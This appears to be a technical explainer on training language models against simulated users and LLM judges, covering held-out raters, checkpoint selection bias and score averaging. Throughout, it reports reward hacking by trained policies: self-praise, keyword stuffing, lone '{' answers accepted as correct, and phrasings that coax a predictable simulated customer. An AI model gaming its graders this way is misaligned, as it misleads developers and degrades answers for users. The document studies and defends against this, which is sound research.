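# Held-out evaluators and selection leakage in training with simulated raters

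## Simulated raters, checkpoints and the three uses of a score

A simulated rater, or evaluator, is a language model that stands in for a person while developers train or test another language model. It may write the user's side of a conversation, score the answers, or do both. Simulated raters are useful where no program can check whether an answer is right, as in open conversation. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for language-model agents, treats user simulation as a training paradigm in its own right. A held-out rater is one that developers keep out of training and use to test the trained model. Selection leakage occurs when information from training or the final test influences which version of the model developers keep, and biases that choice or the reported score.

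Suppose a company trains a customer-support assistant against one simulated rater, A, for several days and saves a copy every few hours. It then tests each copy with A and four other raters, B to E, that were not used in training. It averages the five scores, keeps the copy with the highest average, and publishes that average as the measure of how good the assistant is.

Four of the five raters are new to the model, but A still contributes a fifth of the average, and the company has just spent days raising A's score by whatever means worked. A copy with habits that only A rewards gets a higher average as a result, and may beat a copy that scores better with B to E. Even if the company dropped A, the published figure might be too high, because the company picked this copy for its high scores, which may be partly luck.

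### From a prompt to a saved checkpoint

The model being trained is called the policy, and a copy of it saved at one step of training is a checkpoint. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps from policy to checkpoint in enough detail to follow.

Their loop starts with a prompt, which is a short statement of a user's goal, such as turning a website into a PDF. They extracted these goals from WildChat, a public archive of real conversations with OpenAI's models. A user simulator receives the goal and plays the user. The policy sees only the conversation, as an assistant would in real use, and has to infer the goal from the simulated user's messages. The simulator and the policy alternate for up to five exchanges. Two other models, the judges, then read the whole conversation together with the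 goal, and each rates its helpfulness with a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward is the mean of the two ratings.

The update comes next. Suh and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several attempts at the same prompt. They run five conversations per prompt. In the form of the method that Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, write out, each attempt gets an "advantage":

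advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training then makes the answers in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. If the five rewards were 6, 6, 7, 7 and 9 (numbers invented for illustration), the mean would be 7. The attempt that scored 9 would get a strong push upwards, the sevens none, and the sixes a push downwards. Only the differences between rewards matter, so if a turn of phrase reliably earns an extra point from this judge, that point counts as much as one earned by a better answer. A policy can overfit to its rater in this way.

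Each training step in this set-up uses 64 prompts with five conversations each, or 320 conversations in total, and a run lasts about 300 steps. Suh and colleagues score the current policy every 20 steps on 10,000 conversations outside the training set, which gives them about fifteen candidate checkpoints. Park and colleagues keep a checkpoint at every step, while *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes five equally spaced checkpoints per run. Later training can make a policy worse as well as better, so developers often score the candidates and keep the one with the highest score rather than automatically taking the last.

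People could in principle do all of this, and for a small test they do, but training needs too many conversations. Suh and colleagues estimate that a single run uses on the order of 100,000 simulated conversations and takes about three days on eight graphics processors. They recruited 283 people for their human test, so at one conversation per person, a training run would need about 350 such studies. Simulated users also spare people from dealing with a half-trained model, which matters more in some fields than in others. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, trained a model to conduct first psychiatric interviews, with 48,243 generated patient scenarios available for training. In their human test of 120 conversations, psychiatrists played the patients so that no real patient would meet an unvalidated system. Phan,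 Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, add that conversations with people are difficult to reproduce. A developer can freeze a simulator and test every policy on it under the same conditions.

Simulation still costs money. In their runs, Suh and colleagues used six of the eight processors only for the user simulator and the two judges. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which tests how well simulated users can replace real ones in evaluation, reports spending about $50,000 on calls to commercial models. These costs give developers a reason to reuse raters, because the cheapest judge to use for choosing a checkpoint is one already running on the cluster.

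### The user simulator and the judge

A user simulator writes the user's side of a conversation. A judge gives a score to an answer or to a whole conversation. The two jobs affect a policy in different ways, and Phan and colleagues' notation makes the difference easy to see. They describe a conversation as alternating random draws:

yₜ ~ π( · | Hₜ)  and  xₜ₊₁ ~ u( · | c, Hₜ, yₜ)

Here Hₜ is the conversation so far and yₜ is the policy π's answer. The user simulator u, which also knows the task c, then produces the next user message, xₜ₊₁. Training tries to raise the average reward R(c, τ) over the finished conversations τ that π and u produce together. Because the simulator determines which conversations take place and the reward determines their value, changing either one changes the policy's target.

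A user simulator can shape a policy without giving a score. If every simulated customer states a complete request in the first message, the policy gets no practice asking for missing information, however good the judge may be. A seen rater is therefore one whose behaviour or scores shaped the policy during training. An unseen rater, or held-out rater, played no part in training. Whether a rater is seen depends on the policy. Suh and colleagues trained several assistants, each with a different user simulator, so the simulator used to train one assistant was unseen for the others.

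Developers can hold out the simulated user or the judge alone. In the psychiatric study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the policy and played the clinician, Gemini 3 Flash played the patient, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the interview against a clinical rubric. Schmidgall and colleagues then kept the simulated patient but replaced the judge with another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. Separately, they kept the Gemini judge and had it grade interviews in which psychiatrists played the patients. The study's main test used people in both roles, with 32 psychiatrists as patients and 15 others as graders.

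Suh and colleagues made similar changes. To test an assistant with unfamiliar users, they paired it with simulators that were not used in its training and kept the same judges. To test it with unfamiliar judges, they used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that stop just before the assistant's last answer. The assistant being tested writes that answer, and three models that had no part in training vote on whether the answer meets each item of a checklist. Real people wrote the user's messages, so this test involves no user simulator.

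A test that changes only the simulator will not expose habits that appeal to the training judge. If only the judge changes, the test will miss many habits that work because of how the simulated user behaves. For example, a new judge who reads conversations with the same over-cooperative customer is unlikely to notice that the policy never asks a question. When a developer calls an evaluation "held-out", it is worth asking whether the simulator or the judge was held out.

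The simulated user and the judge are not always separate. Most user simulators only write messages, and a judge has to supply the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single model that privately rates the assistant's last answer from 1 to 5 and then writes the user's next message. Running no separate judge cuts the computation in a training run by more than half. But replacing that model changes the user and the judge together, so if the policy then does worse, a developer cannot tell from that test alone which change was responsible.

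### Unseen prompts and unseen raters

When machine learning developers hold something back for testing, it is usually data, which for a language model means prompts. Park and colleagues train models to recognise what a speaker implies without stating it. To choose a checkpoint, they generate a new pool of questions, sample 100 for each of six kinds of implied meaning, and discard any that also appear in the training data. However, they use the same judge that supplied the training reward, so, as they note, their selection score is the training reward computed on held-out data.

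Scoring a policy on new prompts with the same judge can catch memorisation, because a policy that had only learned the answers to its training questions would do badly. It is a poor check for overfitting to the judge, because a habit that raises the judge's score usually works on new prompts too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrites an agent's instructions. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser arrived at instructions that wrapped every explanation in a fixed preamble full of them. Such a preamble fits new questions as well as old ones, so the score on new prompts rises with the training score, and their agreement is falsely reassuring.

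In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), too, the training judge scores the held-out examples. The paper concludes that the gains do not seem confined to the training prompts, but it says that no comparison across judges exists yet and leaves open how reliable the judge is. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* goes further and splits its evaluation prompts into one set for selection and another for reporting. In its chat task, however, the same reward model, a model trained to output a score, rates the answers to both sets.

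*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a large model as a judge only during evaluation, so that its verdict does not depend on the training reward. Phan and colleagues separate tasks from users in their tests. Three of the eight test environments are new to the policy, as are all nine user models used in them.

The tests below all use at least some prompts that the policy did not train on. They differ in who plays the user and who gives the score.

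| Test | User's side | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, choice of checkpoint | none (single questions) | seen judge |
| Suh and colleagues, choice of checkpoint | seen simulator | seen judges |
| Suh and colleagues, other simulators | unseen simulators | seen judges |
| Suh and colleagues, WildBench | real conversations | unseen judges |
| Schmidgall and colleagues, main simulated test | seen simulator | seen judge |
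| Schmidgall and colleagues, second judge | seen simulator | unseen judge |
| Schmidgall and colleagues, acted patients, automatic grading | psychiatrists | seen judge |
| Phan and colleagues, nine user models | unseen simulators | task reward |

### To train, to select, to report

A developer can use a score to train a model (the score feeds into the update), to select which checkpoint to keep, and to report to other people how good that checkpoint is. The company in the opening example used A's score for all three.

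Each use makes the score somewhat less reliable for the next. Training pushes the policy towards whatever A rewards, so a later rise in A's score may reflect better answers or closer adaptation to A, and the two can't be distinguished from the score alone. Selecting checkpoints by A's score then favours those most adapted to A, and reporting that score counts the adaptation as quality.

A rater that took no part in training is free of that bias, but choosing a checkpoint by its score introduces another. If fifteen checkpoints are equally good, their scores will still differ a little, because the test covers a limited number of prompts and raters are not perfectly consistent. The checkpoint with the highest score is then just the luckiest, and its score overstates how good it is. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends treating the observed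 best checkpoint as an estimate that depends on the data, and freezing the choice before any independent evaluation. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) is an example of this practice. It compares the starting model and five later checkpoints on a development set, Dev-150, and fixes the choice at checkpoint 100 before running the final evaluation on a separate set, Final-945.

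Both papers divide test items. The same reasoning applies to simulated raters and calls for two separate groups of unseen raters. A developer uses the first, the selection panel, to choose a checkpoint, and then consults the second, the reporting panel, once to measure the chosen checkpoint. A rater on the selection panel cannot also serve on the reporting panel for that choice, even though it played no part in training. If a later round of training uses its scores, it becomes a seen rater for the resulting policy.

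By these definitions, Suh and colleagues had something close to a reporting panel in their three WildBench judges, but no selection panel. They chose the checkpoint using the training simulator and training judges, on prompts that were new to the policy. This setup can give a fair score to the chosen checkpoint, but it gives much less assurance that no earlier or later checkpoint would have served users better.

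## How a policy overfits to the rater that trains it

A rater's score reflects both how good an answer is and what the rater gets wrong about it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

J(x, y) = r(x, y) + B(y) + ε

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the answer's true quality, B the judge's bias towards features such as length or flattery, and ε random error. The policy can't learn much from ε, because a lucky score for one answer does not repeat on the next. But training rewards any increase in J, whether it comes from r or B, so the policy can learn to exploit the judge's bias as well as to improve its answers. Researchers call this exploitation reward hacking.

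Early in training, most of the gain is usually quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that helps to explain why. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed. An answer that scores s points above average is then better than average by an expected

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

As a hypothetical example, suppose the quality of attempts at a prompt has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, 80% of a lead in score then reflects better quality. Suppose the policy then learns to answer competently nearly every time, so the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.25 while that of the error stays the same. Quality now accounts for only 20% of a lead, and most of the score differences that GRPO learns from are the judge's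 mistakes.

The formula does not explain why quality would fall. Under its assumptions, a higher score always goes with better answers on average, even if only slightly better. Quality can drop while the score rises only if exploiting the rater's error also makes the answers worse. For instance, a policy that pads its answers to score well with a judge that favors length also makes them harder to use.

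Human ratings were too expensive for Gao and colleagues' experiment, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences. As a policy trained against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. The researchers fitted the gold score in reinforcement learning with R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, a measure of how far the policy's answers have shifted. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons led to better gold scores.

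Training the proxy on more comparisons helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by at most about 40%. Retraining the proxy on the policy's latest answers also helps, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) still found a small amount of overfitting after four rounds in every design tested. All three studies concern reward models fitted to preference data. A simulated rater is more often a general language model with instructions, so the same curves may not apply, but the same rise and fall has been observed with simulated raters too.

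### A customer who is too predictable

A policy can overfit to a simulated user even when the reward is an exact check. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains customer-service agents that look up and change database records while talking to a customer simulated by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. The agent cannot persuade the program, but it can influence what the simulated customer says next.

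To see whether agents exploit this, Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once with the simulator's temperature at 0.1 and once at 1.0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At 0.1 the simulated customer reacts to the same message in much the same way every time, while at 1.0 its replies vary. They tested both agents during training on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in one test, as it had in training, and GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with, played the customer in the other.

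Training rewards climbed faster and ended higher for the agent trained at temperature 0.1 than for the one trained at temperature 1.0. The 0.1 agent also kept its high scores to the end when tested with DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, however, its retail score rose until about step 600 or 700 and then fell sharply. The 1.0 agent's scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the 0.1 agent.

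Zeng and colleagues infer from the curves that the first agent had learned phrasings that draw hints or favourable replies from one particular customer. If GPT-4.1 were simply a more difficult customer, the score would be lower throughout training and would not peak in the middle. The comparison uses only one unseen simulator, so it can't show how common the problem is or when it would appear with others.

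Although the benchmark tasks were not used for training, the decline appeared only when the customer was also new. This matters for interpreting the project's main result, a 79.5% success rate on τ²-Bench. Zeng and colleagues trained that agent at the safer temperature of 1.0, but they measured its success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, while several rival models in the comparison faced GPT-4.1.

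Raising the temperature adds variety only within the range of one model's typical behavior, and Zeng and colleagues suggest using several different models as customers. A better simulator may also help. Phan and colleagues built one from human conversations, and agents trained with it beat agents trained with GPT-5.5 under all nine unseen user models, which suggests that a more capable general model is not always better for training.

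### Credit for criteria that the answer does not meet

When the rater is a judge, we can see which of the judge's individual mistakes a policy learns to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". A judge, which they call the verifier, decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

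Researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They did this in medicine and in science, and within each field the runs differed only in the verifier. A panel of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers against the same rubrics but never supplied a reward. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92% in both fields.

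When a training score goes up, some of the new credit is deserved. Mahmoud and colleagues measure the rest with an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate(t) = Σ w · N(t) · J(t) / Σ w · N(t)

The sums run over all test prompts and criteria, and w is a criterion's weight. N(t) is 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion at checkpoint t but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. J(t) is 1 if all three panel members say the answer does not meet the criterion. So if a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The estimate is cautious because a criterion does not count as exploited if any panel member accepts it.

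When the policy was trained with the weak verifier, the verifier's score climbed steeply in both medicine and science, while the score from the panel of three unseen judges rose much less and levelled off. Of the new credits the verifier gave, the share that all three judges considered wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science by the later checkpoints.

The starting values are high because the untrained policy met few criteria. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria before training, but the panel judged that the policy met only about a quarter of them, so wrong credits were already a large part of the total. The increase during training is more informative. It probably didn't happen just because the policy ran out of criteria it could actually satisfy, since the rate showed no upward trend in the runs with the strong verifier, even though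 those policies improved more. In those runs, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

The policy seems to have found more verifier errors of the same few kinds, and no new kinds. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to help sort 53,447 cases in which a verifier wrongly gave credit. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the verifier inferred something that was not in the answer, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both verifiers, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors.

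A separate test suggests that the answers did get worse. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers here. The policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. By the published scores, it lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper's text reports a quarter. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

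A larger policy did not prevent the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again rose by about 25 percentage points from a start near 39%. A stronger verifier helped but did not remove every way of gaming the reward, since policies trained with it still lost to the starting model when judges compared answers without the rubric.

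### When exploitation begins

Nobody knows all the biases of a natural judge, so it is hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a bias of their own. One judge scores the answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge adds 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature, such as a sentence of self-praise. The policy trains on the total, and the first judge's score measures quality.

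Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in eight settings, testing four features on each of two task sets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct. They date the onset of exploitation to the first step at which the average total score exceeds the clean score by a set margin and the feature appears in a set share of the top-scoring answers. Because these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations and took the most frequent result.

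| Feature that earned the bonus | Tasks | Onset (step) | Range over the twelve combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm or reassuring tone | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 |
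| Warm or reassuring tone | VerInstruct | none seen | – |
| Fixed format | HealthBench | none seen | – |

The bonus was the same size each time, but the step at which exploitation began varied by a factor of seven, and in two settings it never began. Wang and colleagues link the timing to how often the feature appeared in good answers during the first 60 steps. Friendly closing remarks were about as common in good medical answers as in bad ones, so ordinary training did nothing to discourage them. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the policy took much longer to pick it up. With only six onsets, this is little more than a correlation. The size of the bonus also matters. On HealthBench, raising the bonus for particular words from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70.

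Exploitation was severe even when it began late. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. In the run that rewarded self-praise, exploitation began only at step 460, but the score still ended at 36.1, well below where it had started. A developer who judged that run healthy at step 400 would have been right at the time.

A bonus worth half the scale is probably larger than most natural biases, so these step numbers don't indicate when an ordinary run will go wrong. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, study flaws that judges already have. For example, some models that check mathematical answers accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of their 36 main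 runs, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. In only six of those 12 runs was it also the pattern that the judge accepted most readily.

A more accurate judge can therefore be more dangerous to train against. Of two related judges in the study, one graded 97.9% of answers correctly and the other 93.3%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, while the other accepted it on 13%. Ordinary accuracy tests include few answers like this, but a policy may produce them during training.

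Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, possibly because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If one attempt in a group of eight gets credit, its advantage is about 2.5. If six get credit, each has an advantage of about 0.5. A trick that works where honest attempts fail is therefore reinforced much more strongly. But the untrained model produced these exploits in just 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them through fine-tuning. Control runs without planted exploits showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

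### Which score peaks last

An unseen panel can show when a policy has stopped improving, but it is costly to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no rater, the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric along with the question and have it write ten answers. They then compute how probable the same policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

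gap(t) = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)]

The logarithms are averaged over tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without being shown the rubric. If the policy instead drifts towards answers that only satisfy a lenient verifier, the gap should stop closing, as it did under the weak verifiers. Within each of the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97.

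For the medical run with the weak verifier, the measures peaked at these steps:

| Measure | Role in training | Peak (step) |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, marked by GPT-4.1 | none | 200 |
| Three-model panel | none | 250 |
| Self-internalization gap | none | 250 |
| Weak verifier's own score | supplied the reward | 450–475, the end of the run |

Single numbers make the earlier peaks look sharper than they are. The panel's score was 0.379 at both step 250 and step 350, and fell to 0.360 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each setting, so a repeat might move the peaks. The order of the peaks was less uniform in the larger models. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the panel's score peaked at step 200 of 450. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it was highest at step 400, the last checkpoint of a shorter run, while the self-internalization gap peaked at step 325.

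Stopping at the training verifier's peak lowered the panel score only slightly in these runs, by 0.45% to 1.81% across the three sizes compared with the best checkpoint. Using the self-internalization gap to decide when to stop lowered it by at most 0.13%. The loss depends on how far quality falls after its peak, and in the retail test with GPT-4.1, quality fell steeply.

With the strong verifier, the panel score, the gap and the verifier score all peaked near the end, so a late peak in the training score is not in itself a sign of overfitting. In all four main runs, the training score was highest at the final checkpoint or within 25 steps of it, whether the answers were still improving or had been getting worse for 200 steps.

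## How the mean over all raters biases the choice of checkpoint

A training rater's score often keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. When a developer averages that score with the scores of held-out raters, the average includes part of the rise. Whether this changes which checkpoint the developer chooses depends on the share of training raters in the average and on how far the two groups' scores have diverged.

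### How large a share is too large

Let S be the mean score from the seen raters, U the mean score from the unseen raters, and w the share of raters that are seen. If every rater counts equally, the all-rater mean is

M = wS + (1 − w)U

Now compare two checkpoints from the same run. Between the earlier and the later one, S rises by R points and U falls by F points. The later checkpoint has the higher all-rater mean whenever

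wR > (1 − w)F

The scores in this example are invented.

| Rater | Step 400 | Step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| A (seen) | 70 | 84 |
| B (seen) | 70 | 82 |
| C (unseen) | 62 | 57 |
| D (unseen) | 60 | 58 |
| E (unseen) | 61 | 55 |
| Seen mean, S | 70.0 | 83.0 |
| Unseen mean, U | 61.0 | 56.7 |
| All-rater mean, M | 64.6 | 67.2 |

All three unseen raters score step 800 lower than step 400. But the seen raters make up 40% of the panel, so their 13-point rise adds 5.2 points to the all-rater mean, while the unseen raters' 4.3-point fall subtracts only 2.6. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest all-rater mean therefore chooses step 800.

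The two checkpoints tie when w equals F / (R + F), which here is 4.33 / 17.33, or 0.25. With A and B in the average, step 400 would win only if there were at least seven unseen raters like C, D and E, so a simple majority of unseen raters is not enough.

The break-even share can be much lower than 25%, because training acts directly on S and only indirectly on U. If S rose by 13 points and U fell by one, a share of 7% would be enough for a tie, although choosing the wrong checkpoint would then lower U by only one point. If S rises by R, U can fall by up to wR / (1 − w) without lowering the all-rater mean. That limit is 8.7 points in the example, and about 3 points if only one rater in five is seen. Real declines can be steep. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that a story-writing policy's rating from a reference judge fell from a peak of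 803 to 501 by step 460.

### A worse checkpoint and an inflated score

Including the seen raters also inflates the published score. The all-rater mean exceeds the unseen mean by w(S − U), which is 10.5 points at step 800. Some of that may be ordinary leniency, since A and B may have given higher marks from the start. Changes between checkpoints are easier to interpret because constant leniency cancels out. The all-rater mean overstates the change by w times the difference between the seen and unseen raters' changes, or 0.4 × 17.3 = 6.9 points, so a fall of 4.3 points in the unseen mean appears as a gain of 2.6.

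Using the all-rater mean can inflate the published score or lead a developer to choose a worse checkpoint, and either can happen without the other. A developer who chooses by the unseen mean but publishes the all-rater mean keeps step 400 and reports 64.6, although the unseen raters score that checkpoint at 61.0. If the developer instead chooses by the all-rater mean and publishes only the unseen raters' scores, the reported 56.7 is accurate, but the checkpoint is the worse one.

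Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, distinguished overfitting in model selection from the over-optimistic performance figures that result, for older kinds of machine learning. In one experiment, they tuned a classifier's settings on each of 1,000 small data sets to reduce its estimated error. On average, the estimated error kept falling throughout, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 rounds of tuning and then slowly rose, so the tuning itself had overfitted. They found that the effects of overfitting in selection were often as large as the differences between learning algorithms.

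A run can also improve by much less than its training judge indicates. *SeekJudge* (2026) compares reward models for agents that operate computer programs. Each training attempt received one verdict from the reward model and another from fixed rules that check the result. Over 75 steps with a reward model called CUAJudge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to CUAJudge but only 5.1 according to the rules. With SeekJudge as the reward model, it rose by 13.7 points according to SeekJudge and 9.5 according to the rules. An equal average of both verdicts would have shown a gain of 17.6 points for the agent trained with CUAJudge and 11.6 for the one trained with SeekJudge, so the agent with the smaller real gain would have looked better.

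### Score scales act as weights

The formula for M gives every rater the same weight, but a rater whose scores vary more between checkpoints has more influence on the choice of checkpoint.

A constant difference in strictness between raters does not affect the choice of checkpoint. If E scored every checkpoint 20 points lower, every all-rater mean would fall by four points and the order would stay the same. Similarly, Afrin and Shihab (2026) note in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a judge's fixed offset changes the reported score but not which answer to a prompt is chosen.

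These offsets can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference score and the strictest 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Their correlations with the human scores were still similar, between 0.47 and 0.56.

An offset cancels only if it is the same for every checkpoint. Sunkavalli found that scores dropped by 133 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. A proportional drop on a 100-point scale in one of five raters lowers the mean by 2.7 points. In the example above, a model update between the scoring of step 400 and step 800 could therefore cancel step 800's entire lead or unfairly lower a later checkpoint's score.

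Differences in the range of scores that raters use affect the choice of checkpoint even when no model changes. On two of four sets of English essays, all 11 judges in Sunkavalli's study scored good and bad essays closer together than a human grader did. The pattern was absent in another set and reversed in the last. If C, D and E compressed the differences between checkpoints by half, the fall in U would be 2.2 points, and the break-even share of seen raters would drop from 25% to 14%.

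The components of a single score can have unequal influence too. *Wnuan* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about a company's internal knowledge, reports a rise of 0.238 in its validation reward. Accuracy contributed 0.118 and the answers' semantic quality 0.042. The remaining 0.079, a third of the total, came from putting answers in the required format.

### What other averages repair

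We can see what other rules would do by adding a hypothetical step 600, which A and B score at 77 and 76, and C, D and E score at 61, 60 and 59.

| Rule | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rater mean | 64.6 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 800 |
| Mean of standardised scores | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.34 | 600 |
| Median | 62 | 61 | 58 | 400 |
| Minimum | 60 | 59 | 55 | 400 |
| Unseen mean | 61.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 400 |

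Standardising a rater's scores here means subtracting their mean over the three checkpoints and dividing by their standard deviation. A's 14-point climb then has no more influence than D's two-point drop. This rules out step 800, but A and B still shift the choice towards later training, and step 600 is selected. However, if D's two-point drop was just noise, standardising gives that noise the same weight as a real difference.

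Afrin and Shihab instead set each judge's scale on separate calibration data. This makes a point from one judge comparable to a point from another and avoids stretching small differences between checkpoints. But it does not reduce the rise in scores from exploitation, because the policy learned to exploit A and B only during training. Afrin and Shihab also warn that converting scores to ranks does not by itself justify adding them across judges, and Raychev and colleagues note that ratings fitted separately for different judges do not share a numerical scale.

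Standardising may also change very little. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 models graded one another's answers. Standardising each judge's scores moved no model more than two places in the ranking, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.979. But the study compared finished models, not successive checkpoints trained against some of the judges.

The median works in the example because the seen raters are a minority, two of the five. They give the two highest scores, so the median is the highest unseen score. It is still slightly inflated, at 62 rather than 61.0 for step 400. With three seen raters, the median would be the lowest seen score and would no longer protect against the bias.

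A and B don't affect the minimum as long as they give the highest scores. *WOODS* (2022), a benchmark for time-series models under changed conditions, defines a similar worst-case rule and an average, both of which include the conditions used in training. But a rater's strictness can change which checkpoint the minimum selects. If A scored every checkpoint 20 points lower, a difference within the range that Sunkavalli found, the three minimums would be 50, 57 and 55, and the minimum would select step 600. The mean would still select the same checkpoint as before.

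### Early stopping, settings and prompts

A developer who never compares saved checkpoints can still make the same mistake. Many developers end a run when its score stops improving. In the example, the all-rater mean is still rising at step 800, so training continues. A developer who keeps the last checkpoint then gets one that the unseen raters score lower than the checkpoint from step 400.

Some methods select checkpoints without a separate evaluation. To avoid the work of validation, *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes averaging the training rewards over only the samples the model is most uncertain about, and finds that this matches or beats selection by validation. If the reward comes from a judge, however, this is the case w = 1. Focusing on hard samples may also make the bias worse, since Lyu and colleagues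 saw policies exploit their judges only on hard problems.

Settings such as the learning rate, or the penalty for moving away from the starting model, also affect how quickly a policy can exploit its rater. A search that includes the seen rater's score will tend to favor settings that allow more exploitation. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used one judge, GPT-OSS-20B, to supply the training reward, to choose the checkpoint by its scores on held-out questions, and to measure the final improvement, from 26.1% to 71.7%. They also tuned the settings on their validation questions. The policy improved on four outside tests with known answers too, by about five percentage points on average, so at least some of the learning was real.

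*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* chooses the settings and the checkpoint together by mean reward. For some comparisons, it shortlists the checkpoints whose rewards are statistically close to the best, then also considers a length-corrected reward. This can reduce the influence of length bias, but it does not correct for biases that the developers have not identified.

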